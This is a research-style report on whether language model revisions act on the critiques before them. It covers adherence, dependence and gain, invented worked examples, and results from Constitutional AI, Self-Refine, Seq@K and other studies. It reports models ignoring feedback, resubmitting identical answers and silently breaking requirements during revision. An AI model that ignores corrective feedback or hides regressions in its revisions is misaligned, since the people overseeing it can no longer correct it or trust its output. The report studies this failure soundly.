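# Whether language model revisions act on the critiques that precede them

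## What it means for a revision to act on a critique

Critique and revision is a procedure for improving what a language model writes. A model answers a request, and then the same model or another one writes a critique that names flaws in the answer and may suggest fixes. Finally, a model is given the critique and rewrites the answer. Some developers run the procedure while a model is serving users, who then receive the rewritten answer. Others run it to produce examples for further training. In either case, a better final answer does not show that the critic found a flaw and the revision fixed it. That is a natural assumption, but it can fail at several points.

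### Four texts and three roles

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) describes one pass through the procedure with four texts: the request x, the first answer y0, the critique c and the revision y1. This notation is convenient for the whole subject. The critic is the model that writes c, and the reviser is the model that writes y1. A judge, which may be a model or a person, scores or compares answers.

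Papers use different names for these roles. Kim and colleagues call the reviser an actor or a refiner. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also uses "actor" and calls its judge a grader. *Feedback as an Interface* (Liu, Tomori and colleagues, 2026), which deals with machine translation, calls the reviser a translator and the critic an evaluator. Often a single model writes y0, c and y1, in which case c is a self-critique.

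In many pipelines the critic also receives a principle, a written rule to apply to the answer. The best-known example is *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant using a short list of principles, called a constitution, and no human labels for harm. They start with a model trained only to be helpful and give it a request meant to draw out something harmful, such as how to hack into a neighbour's wifi. The model recommends an app. A fixed instruction then tells the same model to identify ways in which its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal, and the model writes that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. Another fixed instruction tells it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and it produces a refusal that gives the same reasons. The revised answer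 can then be critiqued and revised in the same way. Bai and colleagues did this four times for each of 182,831 requests, drawing one of sixteen principles at random each time. They then fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on the original requests paired with the revised answers, leaving out the critiques. A later stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model picks the better of two answers, does not use critiques either.

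The loop is still in use, with variations. *Statutory AI* (2026) replaces the general principles with articles of a penal code. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), the critic must return a rationale and a list of required changes, and the reviser's prompt restricts it to "ONLY the specific critique below". Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, train a model to draft, critique and revise within one response. The model critiques its draft against a whole set of principles at once, which it may not have seen in training, and then decides whether to keep the draft or revise it. A recent Anthropic recipe has no separate critique. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, give a new instance of Claude a conversation and the relevant section of the constitution, and prompt it to rewrite the response to fit that section better. A rewrite made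 without a critique is a direct revision. Direct revisions have no c to follow, but they are very useful as a comparison.

### Four questions about one revision

Whether a revision "acted on" its critique sounds like one question. It hides at least four, and they call for different evidence.

A critic can go wrong by inventing a flaw or by missing one. Kim and colleagues have their judge check for both. Under "faithfulness", it marks down a critic that misreads the answer or makes up problems, and under "coverage", one that overlooks major weaknesses. Their other criteria are whether the critique is specific, whether a reviser could act on it, whether it puts important matters first and whether its framing helps. These have less to do with truth. "The second paragraph could be clearer" may be true and still be useless. The judge needs only x, y0 and c to apply these criteria, so it can decide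 whether the critique is right before a revision exists.

Adherence is the extent to which a revision carries out the critique, and a judge must see all four texts to assess it. Under Kim and colleagues' rubric, the judge considers whether the reviser addressed the main requests, whether it did so fully or only in part, whether it interpreted them as the critic intended, and whether the changes go deeper than wording. Adherence does not depend on whether the critique is correct. A reviser that faithfully repairs an imaginary fault has still adhered to the critique, so the judge is warned that a revision may follow a critique closely without being a good answer.

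A revision's dependence on a critique is the extent to which the reviser would have written something different without it. We can't determine this from x, y0, c and y1 alone, because it concerns what the reviser would have written in other circumstances. Let R(x, y0, c) be the probability distribution over revisions when the reviser sees the critique, and let R(x, y0, ∅) be the distribution when it sees none. Dependence is the distance between these two distributions. One can also replace the critique instead of removing it, for example with a critique written for some other answer. Comparing a single revision from each distribution is a poor substitute for comparing the distributions, because language models usually choose their words at random, so two revisions made from the same critique will also differ. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues,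 2022) already distinguished refinement conditional on a critique from direct refinement, which uses no critique.

There is reason to doubt that the revision depends on the critique in the constitutional loop in particular. In the wifi example, the critic's instruction lists the kinds of harm to look for, and the reviser's instruction lists nearly the same harms as things to remove. Without the critique, the reviser would still have the request, the offending answer and the rule. The prompt in *Beyond Preferences* is narrower, but it also tells the reviser to refuse unsafe requests, so a refusal in the revision may not be a response to the critique.

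Gain measures whether the revision is better than the first answer. It is the revision's quality score minus the first answer's, or S(y1) − S(y0). The formula does not include the critique. Gain can be positive, zero or negative; Liu and colleagues observe that a translation revised after feedback may be improved, unchanged or degraded. Gain also covers the whole answer, including parts the critique never mentioned, whereas targeted improvement measures gain only on the aspect the critique named.

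The four questions are easy to confuse because they have the same answer in the ordinary case, when revision goes well. The critic identifies a real fault that the reviser would have missed, the reviser fixes it and changes nothing else, and the answer improves. The answers to the four questions differ only in cases that go less well.

### An invented example

Everything in this example is made up, including the numbers.

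Suppose a request x asks for a notice for a swimming pool's door and sets five requirements. The notice must say that the pool closes from Monday to Wednesday, that the reason is a new boiler, that the pool reopens on Thursday at 7 a.m., and that customers can ring 555 0142 for refunds, and it must stay within fifty words. The first answer y0 reads: "The pool closes from Monday to Wednesday while we fit a new boiler. It reopens on Thursday at 9 a.m. We apologise for the inconvenience." It has two real flaws, the wrong reopening time and the missing telephone number, so it meets three of the five requirements.

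The critique c reads, "The notice leaves out the refund number; add it. It also exceeds the fifty-word limit; shorten the first sentence to 'The pool is shut.'" The complaint about the number is correct. The complaint about length is wrong, because the notice has only twenty-five words. The critic also missed the notice's only other error, the wrong time.

Three revisers now receive the same request, answer and critique.

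Reviser A changes 9 a.m. to 7 a.m. and nothing else. Reviser B does exactly what the critic asked: "The pool is shut. It reopens on Thursday at 9 a.m. For refunds, ring 555 0142. We apologise for the inconvenience." Reviser C adds the refund number but keeps the first sentence as it was and does not correct the time.

To test whether the revisions depend on the critique, suppose that each reviser also rewrites y0 ten times without seeing a critique. A corrects the time in all ten rewrites and never adds the number. B only polishes the apology. C adds the number in nine of the ten, presumably because the request mentions it.

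| Revision | Points of the critique that are true | Adherence | Dependence | Requirements met, before and after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | low | 3, then 4 | +1 |
| B | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | high | 3, then 2 | −1 |
| C | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | low | 3, then 4 | +1 |

Revision A improves the answer but ignores the critique. Its targeted improvement is zero, because the refund number is still missing and the length was never at fault. Anyone who looked only at the gain would credit the critic with a change it hadn't thought of. Kim and colleagues warn that a capable reviser may improve an answer in this way, without following the feedback.

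Revision B follows the critique, and it is worse than the answer it replaced. It fixes a real flaw involving the refund number, which is a targeted improvement. But in shortening the first sentence, it drops the days of closure and the reason, both of which y0 had stated correctly. Each loss is a regression, meaning a requirement that the first answer met and the revision breaks. It would be odd to call the reviser poor on this evidence, because the critique it followed was bad. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the general difficulty that when feedback may be unreliable, a poor revision does not reveal whether the feedback or the model's response to it failed.

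In Revision C, the reviser accepted the critique's true point and passed over the false one, as a good reviser should. Its adherence is rightly lower than B's, so an adherence score means little unless we know whether the critique deserved to be followed. Judging by the ten direct revisions, though, C would very probably have added the number even without the critique. If all ten had left the number out, the same revision, word for word, would have counted as highly dependent on the critique.

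A and C also have the same gain, though one reviser followed half the critique and the other followed none of it. The gain also depends on how answers are scored. The table gives each requirement equal weight, though a swimmer might care more about which day the pool is closed than about the other requirements. Jiang and colleagues instead count an answer as a success only if it satisfies every constraint. By that measure, y0, A, B and C all fail, and every gain in the table becomes zero.

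### Who needs which answer

People who make training data from revisions care first about gain, since y1 goes into the training set and c does not. Revision A would be good enough for them, but revision B would teach a model to leave things out. They also have reason to care about dependence, because rewriting a principle in the critic's prompt will not change the data as expected if the reviser does not use the critique.

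Gain matters little to people who read critiques as explanations. Bai and colleagues kept the critique step partly because it "may provide more transparency into the model's reasoning process", and Bell and colleagues offer their traces as an auditable record of why a model revised its answer. A critique can explain a revision only if it helped produce it. The critique would be a misleading explanation of revision A, and a plausible explanation of revision C that may well be false. Bell and colleagues concede that their results cannot rule out final answers that are unfaithful to the reasoning before them.

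People who train critics need to know how much of an improvement the critique caused. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) object that most such training teaches critics to evaluate answers and never connects the critique with the rewriting. They propose rewarding a critic for the revisions that follow. A similar measure, critique utility, is the share of revisions made with a critique that a judge prefers to the first answer. In the example, a reward based on the revision alone would reward the critic for revision A, to which it contributed nothing, and a reward based on adherence alone would be highest for revision B.

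## Checking whether each point of a critique was carried out

To measure adherence, a judge has to split the critique into separate points and look for each one in the revision. A judge who only forms an overall impression of the two answers can easily miss a request that the reviser skipped or a change that the critique didn't ask for. Going point by point is slower, but it leaves a record that others can check. The procedure has four steps, which a person or a model can carry out.

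1. Split the critique into separate requests. Set aside any that are invalid, such as one that contradicts the task.
2. Mark each remaining request as done, partly done or ignored, and copy out the words in the revision that justify the mark.
3. List every edit, meaning every difference between the first answer and the revision, and pick out the edits that no request called for.
4. List the regressions.

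The first two steps come mostly from Yen and colleagues, whose annotation scheme appears in more detail below. It is best to finish the list of requests before reading the revision, because a judge who knows what changed will tend to think the critique asked for those changes.

The third step resembles a rule that Jin, Mehri and colleagues gave the people who wrote critiques and revisions for *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language* (2023). The revision had to incorporate every point in the critique and make no other changes. This is a little strict as a rule for judging revisions. Correcting one sentence may require a change in the next, and a good reviser may notice a flaw that the critic missed, as reviser A did with the pool's reopening time. Unrelated edits should still be listed separately, because regressions can go unnoticed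 among them.

*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures regressions with a break rate. The paper grades research reports against a list of criteria, each scored 0, ½ or 1. The break rate is the number of criteria whose score falls after revision, divided by the number that scored above zero before revision. Calculating it requires a written list of criteria.

### A worked example

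In another invented case, a school office asks for an email to parents containing eight facts. The trip to the aquarium is on 12 May, the coach leaves at 8.30, it returns at 4 p.m., children need a packed lunch, they need a raincoat, the trip costs £14, the consent form is due by 2 May, and the sender is Ms Okafor.

The first answer reads: "Year 4 will visit the aquarium on 12 May. The coach leaves at 8.30 and returns in the afternoon. Children should bring a packed lunch and a raincoat. The trip costs £14. It will be a truly unforgettable and magical day for everyone. Please return the form soon." It contains five of the eight facts.

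The critique reads: "Give the time of return. Cut the sentence about a magical day. Ask for the consent form by name and give the deadline. Sign the email from Ms Okafor."

The revision reads: "Year 4 will visit the aquarium on 12 May. The coach leaves at 8.30 and returns at 4 p.m. Children should bring a packed lunch. The price of the trip is £14. Please return the consent form soon."

| Request | Evidence in the revision | Mark |
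|---|---|---|
| Give the time of return | "returns at 4 p.m." | done (1) |
| Cut the sentence about a magical day | the sentence has gone | done (1) |
| Name the consent form and give the deadline | "return the consent form soon" | partly done (½) |
| Sign the email from Ms Okafor | none | ignored (0) |

The adherence score is the average of the marks, (1 + 1 + ½ + 0) / 4, or 0.625. A judge who gives no credit for partial work would give a score of 0.5.

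Three of the five edits were requested: the new return time, the missing sentence and the word "consent". The other two, the loss of the raincoat and the rewording of the sentence about cost, were not, so the unrelated-edit share is 2/5, or 40%. Measured in words, the share is about 31%, because 8 of the 26 words the reviser added or removed belong to the unrelated edits. Either measure will do, as long as the judge uses the same one throughout.

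The rewording is harmless, but omitting the raincoat is a regression. The revision dropped one of the five facts in the first answer, a break rate of 20%. It also added the return time, so the email still contains five of the eight facts, even though the reviser did most of what the critic asked.

The score also depends on how the judge splits the critique. If the judge counted the third request as two, one about the form's name and one about the deadline, there would be five requests, three done and two ignored. The adherence score would then be 0.6, and the stricter score would rise from 0.5 to 0.6 for the same revision. Small differences in adherence between two pipelines therefore mean little unless their critiques were split by the same rule.

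### Exact matches, scores and shares

Early studies marked revisions in simpler ways, such as setting a task with only one correct result, which needs no judge. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues used a program to write sentences containing up to ten offensive words from a fixed list, along with the words "nice person". The feedback named one to three of the offensive words, and the model had to remove those and change nothing else. A revision counted as correct only if it matched the target sentence exactly.

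The largest models, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), succeeded 38.5% of the time, or 35.6% for versions trained to follow instructions. Models with up to about 6.7 billion parameters succeeded 1% to 9% of the time. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) repeated the test in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* and got almost the same figures. They concluded that only the largest models could make meaningful use of feedback, and used only those in their later experiments.

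Exact match checks for both adherence and unrelated edits, since an output fails if it keeps a word it should have removed or changes anything else, but a failure doesn't show which problem caused it. The test may also have been too strict. In the example Scheurer and colleagues printed in 2022, the target sentence drops a comma that the instruction doesn't cover, so a model that removed the right word and kept the comma would have failed. Exact match also suits hardly any real critiques, because almost all of them allow more than one correct revision.

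Jin and colleagues, at Amazon, used a score instead. GPT-4 wrote 551 questions with faulty answers and a note explaining each fault. ChatGPT then turned each note into two critiques, one detailed and one coarse. The revisers were ChatGPT and two versions of Falcon-40B, an open model that Jin and colleagues had trained on critiques and revisions. ChatGPT scored each revision from 1 to 5 for adherence, which meant resolving the issues the critique raised and following all its instructions.

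| Reviser | Detailed critique | Coarse critique | Coarse critique, scored against the detailed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, weaker instruction training | 4.86 | 4.85 | 4.77 |
| Falcon, stronger instruction training | 4.90 | 4.94 | 4.89 |
| ChatGPT | 4.99 | 4.97 | 4.94 |

All nine scores lie within a quarter of a point of each other, at the top of the scale. Jin and colleagues took this as a sign that the models revised well and that the critics needed improvement. The scores are weak evidence for that view, though it may be right. One of the coarse critiques says only, "There is a minor error in the response", which leaves a judge almost nothing to check. In the last column, the reviser saw the coarse critique but the judge marked the revision against the detailed one, and the scores barely fell. Either the revisers found the faults without being told where they were, or ChatGPT was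 a lenient judge. It is hard to say which without human marks for comparison.

An example from the same set shows why it helps to check whether a request is valid. One answer gives the usual balanced equation for photosynthesis, in which six molecules of carbon dioxide and six of water become one of glucose and six of oxygen. The detailed critique calls this an error and asks for twelve molecules of water. A reviser that changed only that number would deserve full marks for adherence, but the equation would no longer balance.

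Checking each point separately gives the share carried out, which is more informative than a single score. In *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback*, Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used models to correct summaries that misstated their source documents. One model detected the faulty sentences, a critic quoted the faulty phrase in each, explained the fault and suggested a fix, and a reviser then revised the summary. The researchers read 50 revisions from each of three revisers and checked whether each quoted phrase had changed as the critic suggested. On average, GPT-4 carried out 92% of the points in a critique, a fine-tuned Llama 3 model 96% and a fine-tuned Llama 2 model 69%.

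These averages give each summary equal weight, so a summary with one fault counts as much as a summary with five. They are also high partly because the points were easy to act on. In a 2023 study by Scheurer and colleagues, crowd workers judged that revised summaries of Reddit posts included the most important point of the feedback only 49.6% of the time. The model was older and weaker than GPT-4, but the feedback was also harder to act on than a request to replace a quoted phrase, because people wrote it freely and often about something that a short summary had left out.

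All the models in these studies are long out of date, and the figures are no guide to what current ones do.

### Revisions that do not address the feedback

The fullest study of recent models is by Yen and colleagues, from October 2026. It mainly concerns Seq@K, a way of scoring models that gives them up to K attempts at each task. After each failure, the next prompt contains the task, every earlier attempt and the feedback on each. The run stops at the first success. The score for a task is the probability that at least one attempt passes, and Seq@K is the average over all tasks. The more familiar Pass@K also allows K attempts, but the model sees only the task each time.

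The feedback can be a bare statement that the attempt failed, the raw output of the grader (for programs, a list of failed tests), or a critique by a language model, which may or may not have seen the grading rubric. Yen and colleagues tested 16 models on seven benchmarks. Across 26 pairings of model and benchmark, the gain from four rounds of feedback was largely unrelated to the gain from four more independent attempts. The correlation was −0.08, with a wide interval from −0.47 to 0.31, and eleven of the pairings showed no gain from independent attempts.

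Yen and colleagues also examined the revisions themselves, because a success rate does not show what a model did with its feedback. The most obvious failure is resubmitting the same answer. In two sets of programming tasks, 48% of the revised attempts by Qwen3 Coder Flash were identical to the previous attempt, as were 6% of those by DeepSeek V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did this. A program can detect such cases by comparing two files, so the check is practical for any pipeline.

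Because of a defect in one programming task, the tests called a function by a name that appeared only in the feedback. Sonnet 4.6 renamed its function after receiving the feedback and passed on the second attempt. Qwen3 Coder Flash received the same feedback but submitted the same code three times. Its fourth response pointed out that the names did not match, attributed this to a copying error in the task, and kept the old name. Its fifth attempt was identical to its first. A judge who read the explanation in the fourth response but not the code might have marked the request as done, because the explanation correctly identified the mismatch.

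Other revisions make many changes but don't address the critique. In one example, the model is instructed to act as an adviser on side jobs and decline questions about anything else. The user asks whether AI makes painting irrelevant, GPT-5.2 answers, and the feedback says it should have declined. In every revision, GPT-5.2 still argues that painting matters and changes only the side job it recommends, from painting at live events to pet portraits to commissions. It fails all five attempts for the same reason. Under the four steps, the only request counts as ignored and every edit as unrelated. Gemini 3 Flash, given the same kind of feedback on the task, added the refusal on its third attempt and passed on its fourth.

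To find out how common such cases are, Yen and colleagues collected 14 examples by hand and used them, with 11 randomly chosen tasks, to develop an annotation prompt. Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet separately labelled 68 revisions, and the researchers rewrote the prompt where the two models disagreed. They then froze the prompt and had Claude Opus 5.5 annotate revisions on 102 other tasks.

For each revision, the annotator received the task, the grading rubric, all earlier attempts and their feedback, the new attempt and a line-by-line comparison of the last two attempts. It was not told which model had written the attempts or whether they had passed. It listed the changes requested in the feedback and labelled each as valid, open to interpretation, unclear or invalid. Then it recorded whether the new attempt satisfied each request fully, partly or not at all, with a word-for-word quotation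 as evidence. A request also counted as satisfied if the previous attempt had already met it and the new one still did.

The annotator covered 1,035 revisions. Yen and colleagues left out 62 because the programming tasks themselves were faulty, and another 131 because the feedback contained no valid request. The second number is worth pausing on, since it means that for about one revision in eight there was nothing in the feedback that the reviser ought to have done. The remaining 842 revisions fell into three groups:

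| What the revision did | Revisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied no request, even in part | 186 | 22% |
| Satisfied at least one request fully or partly, but did not satisfy all of them fully | 289 | 34% |
| Satisfied every request fully | 367 | 44% |

The middle group is broad enough to include both a revision that half-satisfies one of six requests and a revision that fully satisfies five. The school email would also belong there.

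The totals also mix different kinds of feedback. Most of the 1,035 revisions followed raw grader output or failed tests, and only 290 followed critiques by a language model, GPT-5.2, which had seen the rubric and phrased its points as questions. All the feedback concerned answers that had already failed, so the reviser had good reason to change something. In a constitutional loop, the critic usually has no rubric and the answer may need no changes. The 22% shows that recent models ignore feedback fairly often, but it isn't an estimate of how often they would do so in such a loop.

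### Revisions that address everything and still fail

Revisions that satisfied no request almost never passed on the next attempt, but many of the revisions that satisfied every request failed as well. Yen and colleagues found that these revisions often broke a criterion that the previous attempt had met. This happened much more on the two benchmarks where an answer must meet many criteria at once than in programming. One of those benchmarks tests complicated instructions, and the other tests reasoning in specialist domains.

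In one example, GPT-5.2 reviewed a podcast for ethical problems and critiqued its own work, but none of its five attempts met all 18 of the task's requirements. The first attempt failed requirements 4, 8, 11 and 16. The second failed 8, 11 and 16, the third failed 4 and 16, and the fourth failed only 4. The fifth satisfied requirement 4, which was to flag damaging generalisations about groups, but it broke requirement 11 by offering rewrites of passages that it should have referred to someone else. By number of failed requirements, the last attempt was much better than the first, with one failure instead of four.

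Under an all-or-nothing rule, breaking a single requirement makes the whole revision fail, so even rare regressions matter. On the specialist benchmark, Yen and colleagues compared each model's first attempt with its best later one and found that only about 2% to 3% of the requirements met in the first attempt failed in the later one. If an answer meets 17 requirements and each has an independent 2% chance of breaking, about 29% of revisions will break at least one. The chance is probably higher for an ordinary revision, because the comparison used the best later attempt from each run.

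The losses are larger in long documents. Chen and colleagues tested five research agents, systems that search the web and write reports with citations. They picked a criterion that the first report failed and had a model write natural-sounding feedback about it. Because they knew which criterion each piece of feedback addressed, they didn't have to split the critique into points afterwards. The agents fully satisfied the chosen criterion more than 90% of the time, but they also lowered the score on an average of 31% of the criteria that the report had previously covered. For four of the five agents, overall coverage fell on all three sets of questions, even though the feedback had named something that was missing. Requests about format alone, which should leave the content untouched, still lowered scores on an average of 21% of previously covered criteria.

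These agents ran mostly on small or older models such as o4-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, so newer ones may well do better. Even so, a pipeline builder who measured only the share of requests carried out would have wrongly concluded that revision was working well.

Over several rounds of revision, a reviser may also undo its own earlier repairs. Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, one of the agents, satisfied 90% of the requests in its first revision. Its third revision satisfied only 66% of all the requests made up to that point, although the earlier feedback remained in the prompt. Anyone running several rounds of critique, as in *Constitutional AI*, should therefore check the last revision against every critique in the series.

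### How far to trust a model's marks

Marking thousands of revisions by hand is expensive, so most pipelines will use a model to judge adherence. Yen and colleagues checked their model annotator by having a second model, Claude Sonnet, independently annotate 165 of the revisions. The two models chose the same category for 80% of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.73. Kappa was lowest, at 0.53, on the specialist benchmark, the only one where the feedback consisted of critiques written by a language model.

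The two models that agreed come from the same company and may make the same mistakes, and three of the revisers were also Claude models. Yen and colleagues had no human annotations for comparison. They did verify that all 2,029 quotations offered as evidence appear word for word in the revisions, though a genuine quotation can still fail to support the mark beside it.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compares feedback written by a model with complaints that users made in real conversations. The model planted one error in each of a set of good answers, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting an essential detail, and wrote feedback explaining how to fix it. A judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then summarised the feedback, compared the flawed answer with its revision, checked for regressions, gave a score from 1 to 5 and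 decided whether the revision had addressed the feedback.

The judge's decisions agreed well with human ones on 94 cases with planted errors (kappa 0.81), but much less well on 63 cases of real feedback (kappa 0.24). Don-Yehiya and colleagues explain that a user who points out a mistake without correcting it may not give the judge enough information to verify a fix. Critiques written from principles seem likely to fall between planted errors and real feedback in how easy they are to check. "Remove the instructions for opening the lock" is as easy to check as a planted error, while "the tone is condescending" is closer to a user's complaint.

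A judge asked only which of two answers is better may not choose the one that acted on the critique. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this on pairs of revisions in which one had fixed the flaw and the other had not. With the stronger of their two revisers, the judge preferred the corrected answer in 54.6% of the pairs with planted errors and 34% of the pairs with real ones. The 34% figure is less reliable, because the same judge had decided which revision fixed the flaw, and it agreed poorly with people on real feedback. The 54.6% figure is stronger evidence, because when the judge was shown a good answer beside a copy that differed only in the planted error, it chose the good one at least 96% of the time. The pairs of revisions contained harder flaws than average, which accounts for some of the drop. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that the judge leaned towards changes of style,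 and two independent rewrites differ in style in many places. Asking the judge about one named point at a time makes it less likely to be distracted by these differences.

People also find regressions the hardest part to check. One of the two human annotators specialized in mathematics and code, yet could not be sure that a revision had introduced no new faults, because the subjects varied so much and the details were so fine. A list of requirements written before the revision makes the task manageable. Most pipelines built on general principles have no such list for each request, so in those pipelines a judge's report of no regressions is weak evidence that there are none.

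## Testing whether the critique made any difference

A revision can follow every point of a critique even if the reviser would have made the same changes without it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* includes an example where this could easily have happened. The task is to summarize the setting of a story about a quiet king, and the first answer describes a medieval kingdom. The critique says the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. The revision adds that the game is Minecraft, a name that is not in the critique but appears in the story, in a thank-you to "Minecraft Steve". The revision follows the critique fully, but a reviser that only reread the story might have made the same correction.

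Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this by having Gemini 3 Flash revise answers containing planted errors, with and without feedback. The model repaired 95.6% of the errors when the feedback explained the fix and 86.3% when it received no feedback. Someone who measured only adherence would have credited the feedback with nearly all of the repairs, but it raised the repair rate by about nine percentage points.

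### Five comparison conditions

A critique changes several things at once. It gives the reviser another attempt at the task, makes it reconsider the first answer, implies that something is wrong, and adds a page of detailed advice to the prompt. It may also contain true information about this particular answer. Each condition in the table adds one of these things to the condition above it, so the difference between neighbouring rows isolates its effect.

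| Condition | What the reviser sees | What it rules out, if the matched critique does better |
|---|---|---|
| Independent retry | the request | another attempt would have done as well |
| Direct revision | the request and the first answer | a second look would have done as well |
| Generic critique | the same, plus one fixed text that would suit any answer | any request for improvement would have done as well |
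| Shuffled critique | the same, plus a real critique of a different answer | any text that looks like a critique would have done as well |
| Matched critique | the same, plus the critique of this answer | |

The independent retry matters most in two situations. One is when a pipeline keeps the best of several revisions. A fresh answer from the same model is on average no better than the original, but the best of several usually is, so the pipeline will show a gain even if none of the revisions respond to a critique. The other is when the reviser is a stronger model than the one that wrote the original answer, because even a single fresh answer from it will be better.

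Shuffling critiques among answers keeps the critic, the tone and the typical length the same, and breaks only the link between each critique and its answer. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), a study of code repair by small models, calls this kind of control a placebo and defines it as feedback that keeps its scaffolding but either loses the details of the error or has them attached to the wrong task. With ordinary shuffling, the critique usually concerns a different request as well, so a capable reviser can see that it is irrelevant. A critique of another answer to the same request would make a harder test. It would also catch critics that write much the same thing about any answer because they only restate what the request or a principle demands.

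A bare verdict, such as "this answer is wrong", is often worth adding as a sixth condition. Every critique implies that something is wrong with the answer, and for some revisers that alone is enough to prompt the revision.

Everything except the critique must stay the same across conditions: the requests, the first answers, the reviser, the rest of its prompt, the sampling settings and the judge. Each condition should also get the same number of outputs. The comparison should include every revision, because discarding bad ones will help the condition that produces the most of them. Some of the first answers should already be right, because if all of them are wrong, any feedback that makes the reviser change its answer will look helpful.

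When the conditions share their first answers, the total gain splits exactly into steps. Write S₀ for the average score of the first answers, and D, G, H and M for the average scores after direct revision and after generic, shuffled and matched critiques. Then

M − S₀ = (D − S₀) + (G − D) + (H − G) + (M − H).

Any of the four terms can be negative, and in practice some are.

### Critiques against further attempts

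The first careful comparison of this kind is in a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained models on human examples of several tasks together: summarising a passage with respect to a question, critiquing a summary, revising it using a critique, and revising it directly. Because the models were trained on both kinds of revision, direct revision was a fair baseline rather than just the same prompt with the critique removed.

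The same models learned to estimate whether an answer had a flaw and whether a critique was valid and helpful. Saunders and colleagues had the model write N critiques of a summary, choose the one with the highest helpfulness score, and revise the summary based on it. They kept the revision only if the model rated it less likely to be flawed than the original, to avoid forcing a change on a good summary.

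Revisions made with the best of several critiques appeared to beat direct revisions, but revisions made with an unselected critique had no clear advantage. Both kinds of revision improved on the original summary for larger models but had little effect for smaller ones. Small models did particularly badly when they had to revise from a critique and could not keep the original. Saunders and colleagues describe the results as somewhat noisy, so the general pattern is better supported than the size of any difference.

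Writing eight critiques, selecting one and revising from it takes far more computation than writing one direct revision. Saunders and colleagues therefore tested other ways to use a similar amount of computation. Writing eight new summaries and keeping the best worked about as well as revising from a selected critique. Writing eight direct revisions of the same summary and keeping the best seemed to work better than writing new summaries, and possibly better than using critiques. The researchers wanted critiques mainly to help people find flaws, which the critiques did, but someone who wanted only better summaries would have had little reason to generate them.

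More recent comparisons at equal budgets have produced conflicting results. In *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), small code models received facts obtained by running their failed programs. These facts offset the harm of showing a model its code alone, but the models still did no better than when they sampled the same number of new programs from scratch. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) reports the opposite for agents in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Late in training, second attempts guided by a critic raised the reward by 7.54, compared with 0.23 for second attempts sampled independently. Some of this large difference could come from seeing the first attempt rather than from the critic's diagnosis, because the only comparison was with an independent retry.

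The retry is a necessary comparison when the first answer comes from a weaker model. Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, studied pipelines in which one model reviews and improves another's draft, with no separate critique. GPT-4o-mini answered 33.3% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, and 87.4% were correct after Gemini Flash revised its answers. But Gemini Flash scored 89.9% when it answered the questions itself and 90.4% when it "revised" a placeholder with no content, so the drafts contributed nothing. In programming, where the reviser had to produce a whole working program, weak drafts did harm. Revisers did much better with an empty code template than with no draft, but significantly worse with the weak model's program than with the template. In pipelines like these, even a faultless critique could make no difference, because the best course is to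 discard the first answer.

### Specific, generic and shuffled critiques

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) popularised the loop in which one model answers, criticises its answer and revises it, for up to four rounds. They compared specific feedback, which identifies a phrase to change and how to change it, with generic feedback such as "Improve the efficiency of the code" and with no feedback.

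| Task | Specific feedback | Generic feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making code faster (ChatGPT) | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review (ChatGPT) | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Inventing acronyms (GPT-3.5) | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

As Madaan and colleagues note, specific feedback scores highest in every comparison in the table. For code, the score is the percentage of programs the model sped up, which rose 3.6 points from 23.9 before any revision. Direct revision accounted for 0.9 of those points, generic feedback added 1.2, and the specific content of the feedback added the last 1.5, or about 42% of the gain. On acronyms, generic feedback came within 2.4 points of specific feedback.

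The zero for sentiment reversal is odd. The model may have been unable to do the task without feedback, or the comparison prompt may have left out something the reviser needed to know. In the second case, the gain attributed to feedback would come from restating the task. Madaan and colleagues also had no shuffled condition, so their results can't separate the effect of a critique's specific advice from the effect of having any detailed critique.

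Kim and colleagues ran nearly the whole series in 2026. They used WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks that a model evaluator scores, here on a scale up to 100. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote first answers that averaged 72.33, then revised them under four conditions. The generic critique was one fixed text about correctness, clarity, relevance and overall quality. The matched critiques came from a critic that Kim and colleagues had trained for this reviser, and the shuffled critiques were the same ones reassigned so that no answer received its own. The reviser, its prompt, the sampling settings and the evaluator were the same in every condition, and the scores included every revision.

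| Condition | Score after revision | Gain | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct revision | 73.30 | +0.97 | |
| Generic critique | 73.34 | +1.01 | +0.04 |
| Shuffled critique | 72.88 | +0.55 | −0.46 |
| Matched critique | 75.11 | +2.78 | +2.23 |

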